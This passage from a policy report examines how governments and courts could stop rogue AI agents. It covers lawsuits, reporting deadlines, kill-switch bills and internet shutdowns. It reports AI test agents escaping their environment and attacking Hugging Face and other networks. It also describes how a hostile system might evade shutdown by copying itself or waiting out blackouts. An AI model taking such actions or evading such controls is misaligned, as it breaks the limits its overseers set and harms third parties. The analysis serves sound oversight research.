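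Courts can also order a company to stop. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks on November 16. He argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that endangers or obstructs the community. He wants a judge to make the company test its models safely and give up profits from risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

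A judge can issue a temporary order within days, and sometimes within hours, if someone brings convincing evidence. But California sued 118 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in an attack. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The suit might make future tests safer, but it came far too late to stop the attack.

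The federal government otherwise relies on cooperation. President Trump's June 2 executive order set up a framework in which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

### What a reporting deadline can do

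Several laws require developers to tell the authorities about serious incidents. The state agencies that receive these reports in California and New York gain no power to shut a model down, but the reports could prompt someone else to act if they arrive in time.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a limit of 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other serious harm.

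All these deadlines run from when the company knows about the incident or has good reason to suspect it. The table shows them counted from two dates in OpenAI's case: June 27, when it got the network-scanning alert, and July 20, when it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The deadlines are listed regardless of whether each law would have applied.

| Deadline | Where it comes from | Report due, counting from June 27 | Report due, counting from July 20 |
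|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | SB 53, imminent danger to life | June 28 | July 21 |
| 72 hours | RAISE Act, from 2027 | June 30 | July 23 |
| 5 days | EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | July 2 | July 25 |
| 15 days | SB 53, other critical incidents | July 12 | August 4 |

The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to July 13, so a report based on the July 20 discovery would have been too late under any of these rules. If the deadline had been counted from June 27, a 72-hour report would have reached officials 11 days before the first theft, and a 15-day report would have arrived the day after it.

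But OpenAI would probably not have had to report anything in June. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the agents had so far misused OpenAI's own network. The on-call staff had also decided that the run could continue, so they were unlikely to see a reason to notify the state.

Reports may be more useful for preventing the next incident. Anthropic, Meta and Google all had incidents in tests with the same contractor, Irregular, and an agency that heard about one could have warned the other two companies. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would send such reports to the commerce secretary. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in. A 15-day limit would have shortened that delay, provided that the law covered foreign victims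 and the agency passed the news on.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran introduced the most developed American proposal for a shutdown power on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The sponsors' copy of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated July 13, a week before OpenAI knew what its agents had done. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) mentions concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident, but those concerns are unfair at least about the timing.

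The proposed US AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to keep working controls for stopping their models, cutting off users and suspending suspicious accounts. The secretary of homeland security, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency, could order a company to use them after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials would get no direct access to its servers and no universal off button.

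A covered incident includes unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. Some other triggers don't require any harm. The secretary could act if a system sabotaged a lawful shutdown, hid its actions from a monitor, gained access to its own weights without permission or pursued a goal its developer never intended. Acting on early signs like these would leave time for a shutdown to work.

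However, the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face. The government could argue that it would, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. OpenAI could answer that the run was still "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and settling the question could take longer than the agents spent inside Hugging Face.

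The bill also covers a system only if developing it took more than $100 million worth of computing, and if the company offers it to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The revenue condition excludes unreleased research models and, read literally, new commercial ones. Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026 and had no revenue in 2025, so the bill could not have covered it before January 2027. This problem disappears if "technology" means all of a company's related models together, and the secretary could revise the definitions by rule.

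A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could go to a federal appeals court. But the bill sets no fixed deadline for carrying out the order. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, notify users and confirm that it has complied "as soon as practicable".

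A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. If its model earned more than $7.3 billion a year, the fine would be less than the sales lost by shutting the model down, so the company might be able to afford to resist for a while. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

The larger weakness is that the bill gives companies 15 days to report a covered incident. The emergency power could work within hours only if somebody told the government sooner, as Amazon's chief executive happened to do over Fable 5. On July 19, officials would have had to learn of the problem, establish the facts and consult two colleagues, so they would hardly have acted faster than OpenAI did.

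A legal order would matter more if a company knew about the danger and refused to stop, which is what Buck Shlegeris worries about. OpenAI's staff let the June run continue, and nobody outside the company knew there was a decision to make. If an official with the power to overrule them had received the same alert, the run might have ended, but the official could have misjudged it as easily as the staff did.

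### Where the bills stand

On November 26 the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on January 3. If it became law in December, the rules requiring companies to maintain a shutdown mechanism would be due in March 2027.

A weaker proposal in the Senate, the AI Emergency Button Act, would require developers of advanced models to install a kill switch but let the companies decide when to use it. Its sponsor, Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, tried to pass it on September 16 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if one senator objects, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He offered a committee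 to study the risks, but Kennedy refused because another study would cause more delay. The Senate has yet to vote on the bill's merits.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would close part of the gap in the Kill Switch Act. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if any of these "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The secretary could therefore restrict unreleased models and act before the damage is done. But the threshold is high. The agents at Hugging Face did limited damage, and a careful lawyer might well have advised the secretary in July that the risk was neither imminent nor catastrophic. The incident could thus have fallen outside the Kill Switch Act because it began in a test, and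 outside the FRONTIER Act because it was too small.

The FRONTIER Act's future is unclear. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican partner. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if that happened. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, thinks he may have to reconsider on AI, one of the few areas with support in both parties. Lau and colleagues also describe a new House caucus of more than two dozen members that intends to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction. It will investigate causes and advise Congress but will have no power to stop anything.

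The British government has refused to adopt a kill switch. Its National Cyber Security Centre published guidance in August on emergency controls for agents. The guidance may help organisations prepare to stop their own systems, but it gives officials no authority over those systems. California's governor has issued an executive order on emergency shutoffs, but such orders ordinarily direct state agencies and can't by themselves create new powers over private companies.

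The table sets out the main options as they stood in early December 2026.

| Option | Status | Who decides | What it could stop | Main source of delay or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | European Commission | A model's availability in Europe | Usually ten working days' notice; doesn't reach internal tests elsewhere |
| US export controls | In force; used in June 2026 | Commerce Department | Foreign access to a model | Wrong legal ground for a runaway agent |
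| Court injunction | Available; California's case pending | A judge | Whatever the judge orders | Someone must discover the problem and prove it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In House committee | Homeland security secretary | Inference, user access or a whole system | Testing exclusion; 15-day reports |
| FRONTIER Act | Under revision | Commerce secretary | Development, deployment or internal use | High threshold for acting |
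| AI Emergency Button Act | Blocked September 16 | The developer | The developer's own system | Adds no outside decision-maker |

### Misuse and interrupted services

Bill Gates thinks the debate focuses on the wrong thing and would rather have mandatory monitoring. Giella reports that he told NBC News AI systems cannot yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist being shut down. OpenAI's agents did take over other people's computers on their own, but he is right about resisting shutdown, because OpenAI could still shut them down once it knew. Monitoring addresses the July attack better than the September 20 escape, when OpenAI's staff had the alert and still took hours to stop the agent.

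Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law to resolve an intrusion immediately, and "far more likely" to use it wrongly. The Fable 5 order supports his second point, because officials skipped an interagency review and may have exaggerated the danger. A government with a general shutdown power could also use it to punish a company it disliked or to help a rival. After a few days offline, the company might lose its customers even if a court later found the order unlawful.

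The Kill Switch Act would offer some protection against politically motivated orders by requiring that an order be proportionate and that the secretary report it to Congress. But the officials the secretary must consult serve the same president and have no veto, and the bill sets no deadline for the report. It also exempts companies' submissions from public-records laws. Some secrecy is reasonable because the details of a security failure could help attackers, but it might leave the public with no way to tell a real emergency from a political one.

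Thierer also worries that companies would meet the government's standard and do nothing more. That would be a problem if the standard were poor, and Knight Capital's compliance staff showed how easily people can certify controls that don't work. But the worry is a weak reason to have no standard, because few companies in ISACA's poll regularly test a shutdown now.

Even a justified shutdown order could hurt people who depend on the model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses, and the harm would be greater for hospitals or power companies. The bill directs the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. It also directs the secretary to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, disable one capability, or move customers to an earlier version, which are milder options that make an order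 easier to give.

Mild first steps are better suited to accidents than to a hostile system. For hostile systems, Gruetzemacher prefers deliberate escalation to automatic circuit breakers. But such a system may take each step as a sign that a harsher one is coming. An agent whose computing power was cut in half could use the rest to copy itself elsewhere. Officials facing that risk might have to start by isolating the system and accept the damage to services that depend on it.

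All these powers depend on the developer being able and willing to obey. The German broadcaster DW points out that the Kill Switch Act would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies, and mentions concerns that models might one day get around a switch. A company that has published a model's weights could obey an order completely and still leave every private copy running.

### Orders that stop at the border

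A national government can bar a model from its market, but agents on foreign servers can still reach the country's networks. Australia could repair its Medicare portal but could not order OpenAI to end a test in the United States. Aviation regulators had an easier task with the 737 MAX because each could ban the aircraft from its own airspace and see whether airlines obeyed.

If copies of an agent were running in several countries, containment would take as long as the slowest government takes to act. In a hypothetical case, five countries need 2, 4, 6, 24 and 72 hours to shut down the copies on their territory. Some copies would run for the full 72 hours, even though the average is under 22, and they could use that time to move back to the countries that had finished first. The defenders against the Conficker worm had a similar problem with internet registries that wouldn't act without a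 court order.

The United States and China have the most powerful AI industries and strong reasons to distrust each other's warnings. Axios reported that after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced on September 25 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue. The channel could reduce the time it takes to detect an incident. If an agent from an American laboratory attacked a Chinese company, Chinese officials would know whom to call, which Hugging Face did not know in July.

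A warning through the channel still wouldn't oblige the other side to stop anything. Officials asked to halt a leading company's training run would want evidence, and producing it might reveal secrets of the company or of an intelligence service. They might also suspect a trick to slow their industry down. Governments could reduce these suspicions by agreeing beforehand what counts as an emergency and what each side must show. In a study for RAND, Somani and colleagues similarly urge governments and developers to settle thresholds and escalation procedures before an incident. This would take little besides officials' time, but it is doubtful that people could agree on warning signs they still dispute.

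### Last resorts

If an AI agent copied itself beyond its developer's machines, the first step would be to search for the copies and remove them one computer at a time. The FBI did something similar in April 2021, about six weeks after Microsoft disclosed an attack on mail servers. Under a warrant, it deleted hidden access points that hackers had left on hundreds of privately owned servers, without asking the owners first. This method does little damage, but it only works on copies that investigators can find and that are within the court's jurisdiction.

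Cutting off computing power would be broader and faster. A government could order the companies that rent out advanced processors to suspend suspicious accounts, or all accounts if nobody could tell which ones the agents used. Suspending all accounts would also halt much of the economy's software, so officials would probably wait until they were sure, and by then copies of the agents might have moved to stolen machines.

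The next step is to shut down part of the internet. In the United States, section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over facilities for wire communication during a war or threat of war. Congress had telephones and telegraphs in mind, and lawyers dispute how much of the internet it covers. Whether a rogue AI system would count as a threat of war is also uncertain, especially if an American company built it.

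A government can shut down a country's internet if a few providers carry most of the traffic. In January 2011, Egypt's government took nearly the whole country offline, most of it within about an hour, by ordering providers to disconnect. The blackout lasted five days, and the OECD estimated the direct cost at about $90 million or more. A large country with thousands of networks and many foreign connections would be much harder to disconnect, and a shutdown today would cost far more because payments, deliveries and hospitals use the same networks.

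Nobody can order a global internet shutdown. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks that exchange information about which addresses they can reach, and traffic takes other routes when some of them withdraw. In a 2025 RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Michael Vermeer considered shutting down the internet worldwide, destroying electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions high above the earth, and releasing specialised software or AI to hunt the rogue system. He concluded that existing tools may not be effective against an AI that has already spread worldwide.

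The electromagnetic pulse could disable power grids across a continent, and other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for an attack. A hunting AI would do less immediate damage, but its makers would have to let it spread through other people's computers and trust that they could stop it afterwards. Even a successful internet shutdown would cut off the responders, who need the network to compare evidence, find the remaining copies and send out repairs. Meanwhile, a copy on a machine with its own power supply could wait for the connection to return.
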